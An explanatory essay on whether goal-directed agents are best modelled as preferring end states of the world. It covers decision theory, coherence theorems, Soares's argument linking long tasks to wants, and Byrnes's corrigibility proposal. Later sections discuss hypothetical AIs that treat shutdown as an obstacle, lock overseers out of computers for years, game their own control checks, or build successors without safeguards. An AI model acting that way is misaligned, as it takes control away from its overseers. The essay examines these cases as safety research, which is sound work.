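# Whether goal-directed agents are best modelled as having preferences over states of the world

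## What it means for an agent to have preferences over states of the world

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices fit together with its beliefs and wants. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, usually a person but sometimes a company or a computer program. In the standard model, an agent has beliefs about what would follow from each action and preferences that rank those possible outcomes. People who reason about future AI systems have adopted this model, and many of them also assume that a capable agent ranks possible states of the world and acts to bring about the ones it ranks higher. A state of the world is how things are at one moment.

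Agents can also be modelled in other ways. An agent might care how a result comes about as well as what the result is. It might care only about what its own sensors report. Or it might have no single ranking, because it consists of several parts, called subagents, with different preferences. The choice of model affects how we should expect the agent to behave, for instance when somebody tries to switch it off.

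### A robot in a warehouse

A warehouse robot has to deliver a crate to a loading bay. It can take a long aisle around the edge of the building or cut through an area where people work. It has a stop button that anyone nearby can press and a camera that reports when the crate is in the bay.

Suppose the robot takes the long aisle and the crate arrives. Several different preferences would explain this, and *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on the formal modelling of agents, offers a way to sort them. It separates the agent from its environment and describes a loop between them. The agent receives an observation of the environment's state, the observation changes the agent's internal state, the internal state leads to an action, and the action changes the environment's state. A utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred things, can be defined over environment states,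 observations, internal states or actions.

The essay gives an example agent for each kind of utility function. A paperclip maximiser has utility over environmental states, since it cares only about how many paperclips the universe contains. An agent with utility over observations might build itself a perfect virtual reality, and one with utility over internal states might pursue only its own happiness. "Twitch-bot", which cares only about twitching, has utility over actions. The essay puts some human deontologists in the same class, because they consider certain acts right or wrong regardless of the consequences.

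One more candidate belongs on the list, the history, which is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish (some authors say "trajectory"). In the warehouse the five look like this:

| Object of preference | What the robot ranks highest | What makes no difference to it |
|---|---|---|
| End state | The crate is in its bay when the job is over | The route, if it leaves no trace |
| History | The crate reaches the bay and the robot never enters the work area | Which of the permitted routes it took |
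| Action | Never turning left | Where the crate ends up |
| Observation | The camera shows a crate in the bay | Whether the camera is pointing at a crate or at a photograph of one |
| Internal state | The robot's memory holds the entry "delivered" | How the entry got there |

Real agents can mix these. The essay mentions utilitarians who also refuse to perform certain acts, and people who care about both the state of the world and their own happiness. It also describes weakness of will as a mixture, in which someone pursues results in some moods and acts from habit in others.

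The first two rows differ less than they seem to. An end-state robot need not be reckless, because much of what happens along the way still affects the end state. A worker whom the robot injures at noon, for example, is still injured when the crate arrives. An end-state preference leaves out only differences that do not change anything the robot ranks, such as a near miss that harmed nobody.

Some preferences fall between those over final states and those over whole histories. *Preference*, a section of the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, distinguishes an achievement goal, which must be true in some final state, from a maintenance goal, which must be true in every state the agent passes through. The textbook's example robot must bring someone coffee and a banana without making a mess or hurting anyone. "Stay out of the work area" is a maintenance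 goal. It constrains the whole history, but an inspector could check each moment separately. "Enter the work area only if a supervisor has waved you through" is harder to check because the inspector has to look at two moments together. "Preferences over states of the world" can therefore refer to preferences about the end state alone or about every state on the way there, and arguments about one do not automatically apply to the other.

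The line between agent and environment is a convention too, as *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* concedes. The robot's memory chip is a physical object inside the warehouse, so someone who counts it as part of the world can redescribe a preference for the entry "delivered" as a preference for a world in which the chip holds that entry. The fivefold list is meaningful only after one has decided what lies outside the agent.

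### Preference, completeness and transitivity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as preferring one option to another when it considers the first more desirable or more worthy of choice. Preference is always comparative. These comparisons form a ranking if they meet two conditions.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it also finds C at least as good as A. With finitely many options, an agent meets both conditions exactly when one can assign each option a number so that the agent prefers options with higher numbers and is indifferent between options with equal numbers.

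How demanding completeness is depends on what a preference is. Many economists identify preference with choice, which makes the robot's preferences automatically complete, because it always does something, even if it only stands still. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, which allows for gaps. If the robot's designers told it to value both speed and quiet but not how to trade one against the other, it may have no ranking of a fast, noisy route and a slow, silent one. This differs from indifference. If the fast route became two seconds faster, an indifferent robot would now prefer it, but a robot with a gap in its preferences would still have no ranking.

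According to the encyclopedia, many philosophers deny that rationality forbids such gaps. The more common demand, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is only that the gaps could be filled without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent whose preferences run in a circle will pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it began, but with less money. Much of the case for the standard model rests on coherence arguments, and this is the simplest of them.

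### Expected utility and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A ranking of outcomes alone is not enough for choices under uncertainty, where it matters how much better one outcome is than another. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used lotteries to measure these differences.

Take three possible end states for the crate, from best to worst: in the right bay, in the neighbouring bay, still on the robot. Give the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. To place the middle one, look for the lottery between best and worst that the robot finds exactly as good as the neighbouring bay for certain. If that lottery has a 3/4 chance of the right bay, then the neighbouring bay has a utility of 0.75. The expected utility of any lottery is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

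EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Now suppose that one morning the long aisle leads only to the neighbouring bay, while the shortcut leads to the right bay but carries a 10% chance that a worker presses the stop button and leaves the crate stranded. The shortcut has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, against 0.75 for the long aisle, so the robot takes the shortcut. If the chance of a stop exceeds 25%, it takes the long aisle. Nothing in this calculation represents the workers' welfare. The robot avoids the workers when they are likely to stop it, but to an observer it looks the same as a robot that objects to entering the work area at all.

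Why should an agent evaluate lotteries by this sum? Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer was a theorem that starts from preferences alone. To completeness and transitivity they added two conditions on preferences between lotteries:

- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

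They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a utility of 4.3 therefore means nothing by itself. Two utility functions with different numbers are equivalent if they represent the same preferences. An agent that satisfies the conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, whether or not it calculates anything internally.

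### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem starts from a set of outcomes and contains nothing about what they are. The warehouse calculation used end states. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, states the same theorem and gives whole trajectories as an example of the outcomes. One could equally use camera images. A robot that ranks histories and never enters the work area can satisfy all four conditions as well as one that ranks end states. So anyone who argues from the theorem to the conclusion that capable agents care about end states has added a premise along the way, and the premise is the disputed part. (What a reward function of a particular form can express is a separate mathematical matter, with theorems of its own.)

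Whether an agent's preferences are consistent can depend on how we describe the outcomes. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, retells John Broome's example of Maurice, who chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, home over Rome because Rome bores him, and mountaineering over home because staying home would be cowardly. These preferences seem circular, but his reasons make sense. The circle disappears if staying home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome. Buchak concludes that no description of the outcomes is privileged independently of the agent.

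The problem with this repair is that a theorist who may split outcomes without limit can make any choices look consistent, and then the claim that an agent maximises expected utility rules nothing out. Most philosophers therefore accept some restriction on splitting. Broome would count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, while James Dreier would do so only if the agent actually does prefer one. The two rules can lead to different results for the robot. Suppose it prefers the long aisle to the shortcut, though the crate arrives either way. Under Dreier's rule, this preference shows that the two deliveries are different outcomes, but under Broome's they are different only if it is rational to care about the route.

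### What Savage meant by a state of the world

The phrase "state of the world" also has an older meaning, and mixing up the two causes confusion. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases in which nobody supplies the probabilities. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) defines a state of the world as a description of whatever the person is uncertain about, complete in every relevant respect. His examples range from whether a particular egg is rotten to the entire past, present and future of the universe. Savage calls what the person cares about "consequences", and remarks that one might call these "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world."

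In Savage's omelet example, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth still unbroken. The two possible states are that the sixth egg is good and that it is rotten. The acts are to break the egg into the bowl, to break it into a saucer first, or to throw it away. The consequences include a six-egg omelet and no omelet. Formally, an act is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state.

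In the warehouse example, "somebody near the shortcut will press the stop button" is a state in Savage's sense, and "the crate is in the bay" is part of a consequence. His theory attaches beliefs to states and desires to consequences, so it has no place for preferences over states. Debates about AI concern preferences over something closer to his consequences. Jeffrey later dropped the division and attached both beliefs and desires to propositions, including propositions about the agent's own acts. In his theory, the robot can rank the propositions "the crate arrives" and "the crate arrives and the robot never enters the work area".

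### Three readings of "best modelled"

The claim that an agent is best modelled as having preferences over states of the world can mean that the model predicts what the agent does, that it describes the mechanism that produces the behaviour, or that rationality requires the agent to have such preferences. Buchak similarly distinguishes three uses of decision theory. Descriptive theorists want to predict choices, interpretive theorists want to infer a person's beliefs and desires from their choices, and normative theorists want to know what the person ought to prefer.

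Two robots show how the first two readings differ. One has a planner that searches through routes, predicts where the crate would end up on each, and picks the best. The other follows a list of turns that an engineer worked out last year. On an ordinary day they drive identically, and an end-state model predicts both, but it accurately describes only the first robot's mechanism. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* openly adopts the mechanistic reading. It supposes that agents maximise an explicit utility function, because its authors expect many training procedures to produce systems that search for ways to reach a goal. That expectation about future systems needs its own evidence.

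Buchak's interpretive use differs slightly from the mechanistic reading. Her interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that make best sense of a person's choices as a whole, allowing for occasional lapses, whereas an engineer with access to the robot's code can look for the ranking directly.

In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais devised a case in which expected utility theory fails to predict many people's choices, though it may still describe how a rational person would choose. One of 100 tickets is drawn at random. In the first choice, a person can have $2,400 for certain or a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. In the second, they can have a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 or one in which 33 pay $2,500, and the remaining tickets pay nothing. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second.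 The two choices differ only in that 66 tickets that pay $2,400 under both options in the first pay nothing under both in the second. These preferences therefore violate independence, and no assignment of utilities to sums of money makes both choices maximize expected utility. Theorists who study how people actually choose have largely given up expected utility as a model because of findings like this. Someone who thinks rationality requires independence can accept the findings and conclude that many people choose badly.

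### Goal-directed behaviour

A working definition of a goal-directed agent is one that reaches the same result from many starting points and despite obstacles. In a related test, psychologists let a rat learn the way to water in a maze, then move the water. Abel and Ho describe a rat that stops running to the old spot after minimal training as showing evidence of a goal, and one that keeps going there as acting from habit.

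Levine applies the same idea to a thermostat. If its output is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, each drop in temperature triggers more cooling, and the room keeps getting colder. The thermostat holds its temperature only as long as the machinery around it stays the same. An agent that kept succeeding through such rewirings would need some model of what each mechanism does. Levine cites a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that makes this precise for a class of simple decision problems. If an agent responds nearly optimally to a wide range of local changes in its environment, its responses and its utility function together determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. The theorem is mainly about behaviour and doesn't establish whether anything inside the agent resembles that model.

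A tester could start the warehouse robot from the far end of the building or leave a pallet across the long aisle. The robot with the stored list of turns runs into the pallet. The planner finds another way, and so does a planner that ranks histories, provided some route avoids the work area. A robot that ranks camera images can be just as resourceful in getting the right image. Goal-directedness in this sense comes in degrees, and it is compatible with most of the objects of preference in the table, because "the same result" may be a crate in the bay, a delivery by a permitted route or a picture on a sensor. To find out which result a robot is pursuing, the tester has to separate things that normally occur together. For example, the tester could send the workers home for the night and open both routes to the right bay. A robot that had avoided the shortcut only because someone might press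 the stop button now has no reason to avoid it, while one that ranks histories by whether they enter the work area still takes the long aisle.

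## The case for modelling agents by the end states they prefer

People give four independent arguments for expecting capable agents to rank end states and act to bring about the ones they rank higher. The arguments concern what an agent needs to finish a long task, what it loses by choosing inconsistently, what people want AI systems for, and what a versatile agent has to know.

### Competence at long tasks

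A warehouse robot that follows a stored list of turns fails as soon as a pallet blocks the aisle. If it had to deliver a crate to a customer on another continent, it would face weeks of problems that its engineers had not foreseen, such as a closed port or a lost document. To deliver the crate despite them, it would have to choose its actions by their expected outcomes.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, makes this argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). When he writes that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense", he means only that its behaviour is goal-directed in the sense already defined. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people would start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it.

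An agent doing a long task in a large, partly unseen world keeps meeting surprises. If it drifted towards a new target after each one, it would rarely reach its original target, so an agent that reliably reaches its target must keep turning back towards it. Soares therefore regards success at long tasks and want-like behaviour, both of which come in degrees, as nearly the same thing. For example, a chess program's ability to win however its opponent moves is also an ability to steer the board into checkmate.

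When Soares wrote, AI systems were poor at novel engineering projects and at writing long series of books, and he thought their apparent lack of wants was part of the same weakness. AI systems have since become better at long tasks. Levine reports that as of May 2026 the best systems succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours. If Soares is right, these systems should also pursue their targets more persistently than those of 2023 did.

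A sceptic could resist his argument using one of his own examples. A writer can produce foreshadowing by deciding on an ending, noting it down and planting hints of it in earlier chapters, and this procedure doesn't require a goal that persists outside the book. An AI might learn many such procedures and become good at long tasks without having a goal common to all of them. His argument is stronger for tasks where nobody could have supplied the procedure in advance.

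Soares mostly avoids claims about an AI's internal states, so his argument supports the end-state model as a way to predict behaviour. For example, we can predict how a competent system delivering a crate will respond to a closed port by working out which response would get the crate delivered. He does say at one point that he finds it hard to imagine such a planner without some strong optimisation inside it, but he offers little beyond intuition for this claim about mechanism.

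He adds, with even less argument by his own account, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Early humans behaved as if they wanted to pass on as many of their genes as possible. They actually wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and the difference became clear when their descendants invented birth control. An AI could likewise finish training with a mix of wants that had only correlated with the intended goal. It would also have learned to get around obstacles, and Soares expects it to treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. A similar worry is central to his later book with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* examines the worry. It describes AIs whose strange drives happen to earn high reward in training and lead to catastrophe when the AIs become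 more powerful or meet unfamiliar situations.

A critical review posted beneath Soares's essay accepts the link between long tasks and want-like behaviour but denies that disaster follows. An AI could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and integrity could take priority when the two conflict. A shipping agent who will not bribe customs officers still gets most crates through by finding another port. To be competent at long tasks, an agent must give results heavy weight in its choices, but it can give weight to other things too.

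### What inconsistent choices cost

Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent whose choices fit no utility function gives up something it values. Yudkowsky collects several of these arguments in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

In the simplest example, a customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to receive a slice of mushroom and pays one cent to switch to pineapple. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free, and he accepts each time. He now has the slice he started with and one cent less. He preferred each new slice to the one he gave up, yet he would have done better to refuse every trade. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available strategy does strictly better.

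In the second case, which involves no trader, Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and cares only about how many lives it saves. A liver transplant for a five-year-old costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he saves two fewer people than he could have and spends an extra $900,000 that could have saved others.

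To rule out such swaps, Robert has to behave as if a life had a price, even though, by assumption, he does not care about money. He might, for instance, accept every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and reject every option that costs more. He does not need to have a number in mind, and may simply have adjusted the budget until he could find no improvement. If nothing on his list costs between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, his choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000. Large options can be exceptions, since he has to reject a programme that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, or $2,000 per life, if he cannot afford the total.

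An agent that values several things faces the same problem. Alice likes both apples and oranges and starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, which is three apples fewer than she started with, so she is worse off however much she values oranges. She can avoid this by trading at consistent rates, and a utility function records such rates for everything she values.

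For choices that involve chance, Yudkowsky adapts Allais's problem. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, and most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with a coin toss in front of it that cancels the game half the time. Suppose that a switch decides which prize a player will get if the game goes ahead, and that it starts at the certain million. Before the toss she pays a cent to move it to the $5 million gamble, because she likes a 45% chance of $5 million better. If the game goes ahead, she faces the first choice, prefers the certain million, and pays another cent to move the switch back. If the toss cancels the game, she has spent a cent for nothing. Either way she would have done better to leave the switch alone. (A player who saw the second payment coming could refuse to make the first.)

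Yudkowsky presents these cases as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and says they are not proofs. For the real argument he points to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, according to which any rule for acting on observations either amounts to Bayesian updating from some starting beliefs or does strictly worse than a rule that does. Critics dispute how much the theorems establish. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that the theorems usually cited do not show that agents who fail to maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The main gap it identifies concerns agents with incomplete preferences.

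If the cases succeed, they support the claim that a rational agent should not throw away things it values. But, like the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, they leave open what an agent should value. An administrator who also cared about keeping a promise to a patient could budget just as consistently as Robert, by counting a broken promise as one more loss.

Yudkowsky also predicts from it that a powerful machine intelligence would look coherent to us, because any inconsistencies that take too many resources for it to remove would be ones people couldn't spot. Levine gives a more concrete reason to expect coherence. Agents with circular preferences lose their resources through repeated trades, so competition may favour agents that behave as if they were maximising something, even if nobody designed them to. How strongly it favours them depends on how often an inconsistency actually leads to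 a loss in the agent's environment.

### A coherence theorem about end states

John Wentworth and David Lorell specify what the agent's preferences are about, and do without trades altogether, in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). They make four assumptions:

- Time runs in steps up to a final time T, and at every step the agent sees the whole state of the world.
- The agent's action can depend on the time and the current state. It has no memory apart from what the state contains.
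- The current state and the action together fix the next state, so nothing happens by chance.
- Only the state at time T has value. Nothing along the way adds to it or subtracts from it.

Under these assumptions, some policies are optimal only if every end state has the same value, which makes every policy optimal. The theorem also shows that the policies that are optimal only in this trivial case are exactly those whose choices are inconsistent between all the end states, either directly or through a chain of other end states.

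The proof works backwards from the end. The value of being in state S at time t is the best value that the agent can still reach from there:

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), over all states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step

An optimal policy always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. Suppose that at time 0 the robot stands at the front or side entrance of the warehouse, and from either it can enter corridor A or corridor B. Corridor A leads to bay 1 and corridor B leads to bay 2, and the robot comes out at time 2.

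Corridor A is worth exactly as much as bay 1, and corridor B as much as bay 2. If a robot takes corridor A from the front entrance, its choice is optimal only if bay 1 is worth at least as much as bay 2. If it also takes corridor B from the side entrance, that choice is optimal only if bay 2 is worth at least as much as bay 1. The two bays must therefore have equal value, and since there are no other end states, the robot's behaviour fits only the trivial assignment, in which every end state has the same value. A robot that takes corridor A from both entrances behaves optimally under any assignment in which bay 1 is worth more than bay 2.

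Suppose there is also a third corridor, open from both entrances, that leads to a dead end where the crate is stranded. A robot that chooses between the bays as before but never takes the dead end is optimal if both bays have a value of 1 and the dead end has a value of 0. An end-state model can therefore still predict that the robot will avoid the dead end, even though its choices between the bays are inconsistent. The model is less informative about the pizza customer, whose tastes are circular. If he picks onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom and mushroom over onion, each must be worth at least as much as the next, so all three must have the same value, whether or not a seller exploits him.

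Wentworth and Lorell use the theorem to answer the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function, since theirs has to be a function of end states. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, instead defends a pressure towards goal-directedness. Wentworth and Lorell's result depends heavily on the fourth assumption. If a theorist can also assign value to earlier steps, she can make any policy optimal by rewarding whatever the agent does at each step. The theorem is therefore non-trivial only where a long stretch of activity has no value in itself and serves something later.

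The argument also requires different routes to lead to the same state. A commenter on the theorem showed why with a similar example, which had two doors and two prize rooms. If the state records which door the visitor used, "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different end states. If histories in which the visitor goes straight ahead earn a bonus, a policy that picks a different room from each door becomes optimal. Another commenter added that if the world always starts in the same state and no two paths ever meet, every path is the best way to reach its end state. Wentworth and Lorell accepted this as technically correct. In a real warehouse, as far as anyone can measure, many routes do lead to the same result, because the floor holds no reliable record of who crossed it.

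Small departures from optimality weaken the proof only slightly. If the robot only comes within some margin of the best achievable value, an inconsistent choice shows that two end states differ in value by no more than a similar margin. A more serious problem is that, by Wentworth and Lorell's own account, the proof fails when the agent sees only part of the world. Real robots and AI systems are nearly always in this position.

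Another objection raised in discussion of the theorem is that it assumes values over outcomes, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences and had to derive a utility function. The reply was that the theorem has a different purpose. According to the reply, most behaviour fits only a short-sighted utility function, about details close to the system itself, but a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave approximately as if it were maximising a function of things far away. The critic still objected that an agent can plan far ahead and have preferences about some resource without trying to get as much of it as possible.

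The theorem supports the predictive reading by providing a test. Anyone with a complete description of a policy in a simple enough world can check whether an end-state model fits it in a non-trivial way. The theorem does not show whether capable agents will pass this test.

### What people want AI systems for

Some people expect AI systems to fit this model because their makers will want them to. People build AI systems to help achieve their goals. A customer who could specify every action in advance would need the system less, since much of its value lies in finding methods nobody had thought of. The Go program AlphaGo found such a method in 2016, when it played move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. The review of Soares's essay describes the commercial pressure to build systems like this. Investors regret that no AI can yet found and run a company, while people worried about AI are relieved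 that AI systems do not seem to pursue long-term goals on their own. Both groups are reacting to the same limitation, so progress on the investors' problem makes the other group's problem worse.

Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, also supports this view. It scores an agent's behaviour with a numerical reward and strengthens behaviour that scores well. Levine notes that the reward function encodes an objective explicitly. Humans and many animals, the only generally intelligent agents we could study before AI, also appear to pursue goals.

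There are good reasons to doubt that this settles the matter. The customer needs the person and the machine together to reach the goal. A manager could decide each morning what the system should work on and let it plan until evening, so that the aims for the year remain hers. This is harder to sustain if the machine is much more capable than she is, because she then has a reason to delegate more decisions. A corrigible system, one that neither resists nor seeks shutdown or changes by the people in charge, might also be very useful without long-term goals of its own. If it helps her with one project today and another tomorrow because she has changed her mind, its goal is better described as "whatever she currently wants" than as either project.

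Developers might also exceed human performance by training a system to imitate human reasoning and running it for longer than a person could think. But the people it imitates have goals, so to predict what a determined engineer would do in a situation nobody has recorded, the system may have to reason from her goal much as she would.

The evidence from nature is weak because evolution produced all of these animals by one kind of blind search, and developers can use other methods. The inference from reward is weak too. Levine warns that a trained agent often does not adopt the reward function as its utility function, especially in surroundings unlike those it was trained in, and cites experiments in which agents learned a different goal. Customers also care about how a robot reaches its goal. Someone who buys a delivery robot wants the crate in its bay, but she also wants the robot not to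 frighten her staff or break the law on the way.

Customer demand therefore helps predict which systems people will build, though they could choose to build others. It gives no reason to think that rationality requires preferences over end states. It is evidence of how those systems work internally only if training reliably gives them the customer's goal.

### What a versatile agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that achieves a wide range of goals on request must have learned a predictive model of its environment, however its developers trained it.

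The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. An agent can get from any state to any other, the probabilities of moving between states do not change over time, and the agent sees the current state in full. A simple goal is a condition on states and actions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and a larger goal can allow several alternative sequences. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions, each with the required result, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

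The agent takes in a goal and the history so far and puts out an action. Richens and colleagues assume only that it is competent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's policy alone, one can compute an estimate P̂ that satisfies

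|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose the robot gets through the shortcut without a stop 90% of the time, and its failure rate is 10%. If it can handle goals with 21 sub-goals, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability, and if it can handle 2,001, the estimate is within 0.01. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it meets the standard for goals with enough sub-goals.

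A tester can extract the unknown probability without looking inside the agent by offering it a choice whose best answer depends on that probability. The tester tells the robot to try the shortcut 20 times and achieve one of two results, either at most k successes or more than k. The robot must commit to one with its first move, turning left for "at most k" or right for "more than k". The tester then repeats the request with different values of k. If each try has a 90% chance of success, "at most 17" is less likely than not and "at most 18" is more likely than not, so an optimal robot switches from right to left at 18. Dividing 18 by 20 gives 0.9.

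Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can learn anything about the probabilities from the policy of an optimal agent if its every goal must come true immediately after its first action. They also tested their method on agents trained on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, because all of them failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

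The original theorem covers agents that see everything and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, provided that the failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two results by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The extended theorem gives a looser guarantee. For the shortcut, with a failure rate of 10% and goals of depth 41, the possible error rises from about 0.07 to about 0.16. Cifuentes also shows that goals with just two alternative sequences are enough to recover the model from an agent that does not act at random.

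Cifuentes discusses an odd feature of the extension to hidden states, which is that an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it, because goals refer to the true states of the world. In his proof the agent reasons only about its first move and can then act at random, because nothing penalises it for taking a long time. If goals referred to observations instead, an agent to which every state looked the same could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the world beyond its observations. The guarantee therefore does not carry over to agents whose goals refer to observations.

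These theorems concern what an agent knows and do not establish what it prefers. They describe an agent that pursues whatever goal the tester gives it. Many of those goals are not end states, because they can require particular actions or a particular order of events, as repairing the machine does. A robot that ranks histories needs to predict the results of its actions just as much as one that ranks end states, if only to find a route that avoids the work area.

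Even as evidence about mechanism, the result is limited. It shows that the policy contains the information needed to simulate the environment but, as Richens and colleagues point out, not how the agent uses that information or whether it plans with it at all. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and their theorem derives a model from a policy and a goal. Someone who observes only the behaviour has only the policy, and Levine notes that the same behaviour is compatible with many combinations of model and goal. If the robot takes the long aisle, it may want to keep out of the work area, or it may wrongly believe that the shortcut is blocked.

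## The case for preferences over whole histories, actions and rules

The pizza customer in Yudkowsky's example finishes with the slice he started with and one cent less. He has wasted his money only if he cares which pizza he ends up eating. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested that the customer may have no opinion about pizza and simply enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. In that case he has spent a cent on entertainment, and his behaviour doesn't show that he made a mistake.

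Byrnes separates preferences over end states, usually those long after a course of action is finished, from every other kind. A ranking of whole histories can represent all of them, even a preference about a single action. For example, a robot that refuses to turn left now ranks every history containing that left turn joint last and all others joint first.

### Keeping people in control

Byrnes is mainly concerned with corrigibility, which for him includes repairing a broken off-switch as well as accepting shutdown. He doubts that a ranking of end states could produce this behaviour, because "the humans will remain in control" describes a stretch of time.

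Suppose an AI is considering a plan to lock its overseers out of every computer for ten years and then hand back full control. If the AI prefers only that people be in control at the end, it has no reason to reject the plan. It may even favour the plan, since ten years of gathering power undisturbed would give it more to hand over. If it prefers that people remain in control throughout, it has a reason to reject the plan, which violates that preference from the first day.

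Making the AI prefer whatever end states its overseer would prefer does not help. Byrnes warns that such an AI might resist shutdown, take the overseer's brain apart to find out exactly what she wanted, and then bring that about.

As an alternative, Byrnes sketches a corrigible paperclip maximiser. The AI considers many possible plans and scores each one separately on how well it fits two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and carries out the plan with the highest combined score. Byrnes thinks an AI could recognise such concepts much as people recognise "going to the football game", which combines actions, a setting and expectations about what happens during and after the game.

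Whether the AI locks people out depends heavily on how it combines the scores. Suppose the lock-out plan gets 9 out of 10 for paperclips and 1 for control, while a plan that leaves people in charge gets 6 and 9. With equal weights, the averages are 5 and 7.5, and the AI leaves people in charge. If paperclips carry 90% of the weight, the averages are 8.2 and 6.3, and it locks them out. A critic of the proposal later argued that an AI powerful enough to be useful would search so hard for high combined scores that it would find plans nobody wanted.

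Byrnes raises three objections himself. One is about how the AI would learn these concepts and what it would do in strange situations where they break down. He answers that it could learn them from books and videos, as people do, and notice when the associations that make up a concept conflict. It could then rate the plan lower or ask a person. He admits that this leaves a hard problem open, but he knows of no argument that it is fatal.

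A commenter worried that the AI would look for plans that fooled its own test for control. Byrnes compared the AI to Sally, who wants to save the rainforest according to her own idea of what that means. She would turn down a machine that made her falsely believe she had succeeded. Byrnes accepts the danger that her idea may differ from other people's in unusual cases. For example, she and her colleague Ahmed might disagree about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet counts as saving the rainforest.

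Byrnes next considers whether the AI might rewrite itself, or build a successor, without the preference for human control. The AI would reject a plan to do this because the plan would score very badly on control, though it might still do it by accident. In a 2025 debate, a critic pressed this point by noting that someone disgusted by picking up insects may happily let another person pick them up. An AI that objects only to committing murder itself might likewise build a successor with no such objection. Byrnes replied that a wish for the world to keep some property continuously, such as people being in control, does not mention any particular agent, so an AI with this wish has a reason to build successors that share it.

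The last objection Byrnes considers is that such an AI could not compete with one that cares only about future states. He points out that people have both kinds of preference and still invented rocket engines. He concedes that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them, and that the extra safety measures his design may need could also make it less capable.

Human inventors are good evidence that a capable planner can have preferences about more than end states, but not that developers could train an AI to give human control the right weight. The sketch contains no procedure for that training.

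### Consequences and counterfactuals

Some readers of the essay rejected its central distinction. One commenter pointed out that histories consist of events in the physical world, so an agent that ranks them still cares about consequences. The commenter proposed a definition. Let d(π) be the history that results from running policy π. A preference over policies, represented by a utility function u, is consequentialist if some function v on histories satisfies

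u(π) = v(d(π))

By this definition, "never turn left" is a consequentialist preference. The definition excludes a preference for a particular number inside the AI's neural network to be as large as possible, because that preference concerns the policy itself rather than what the policy brings about.

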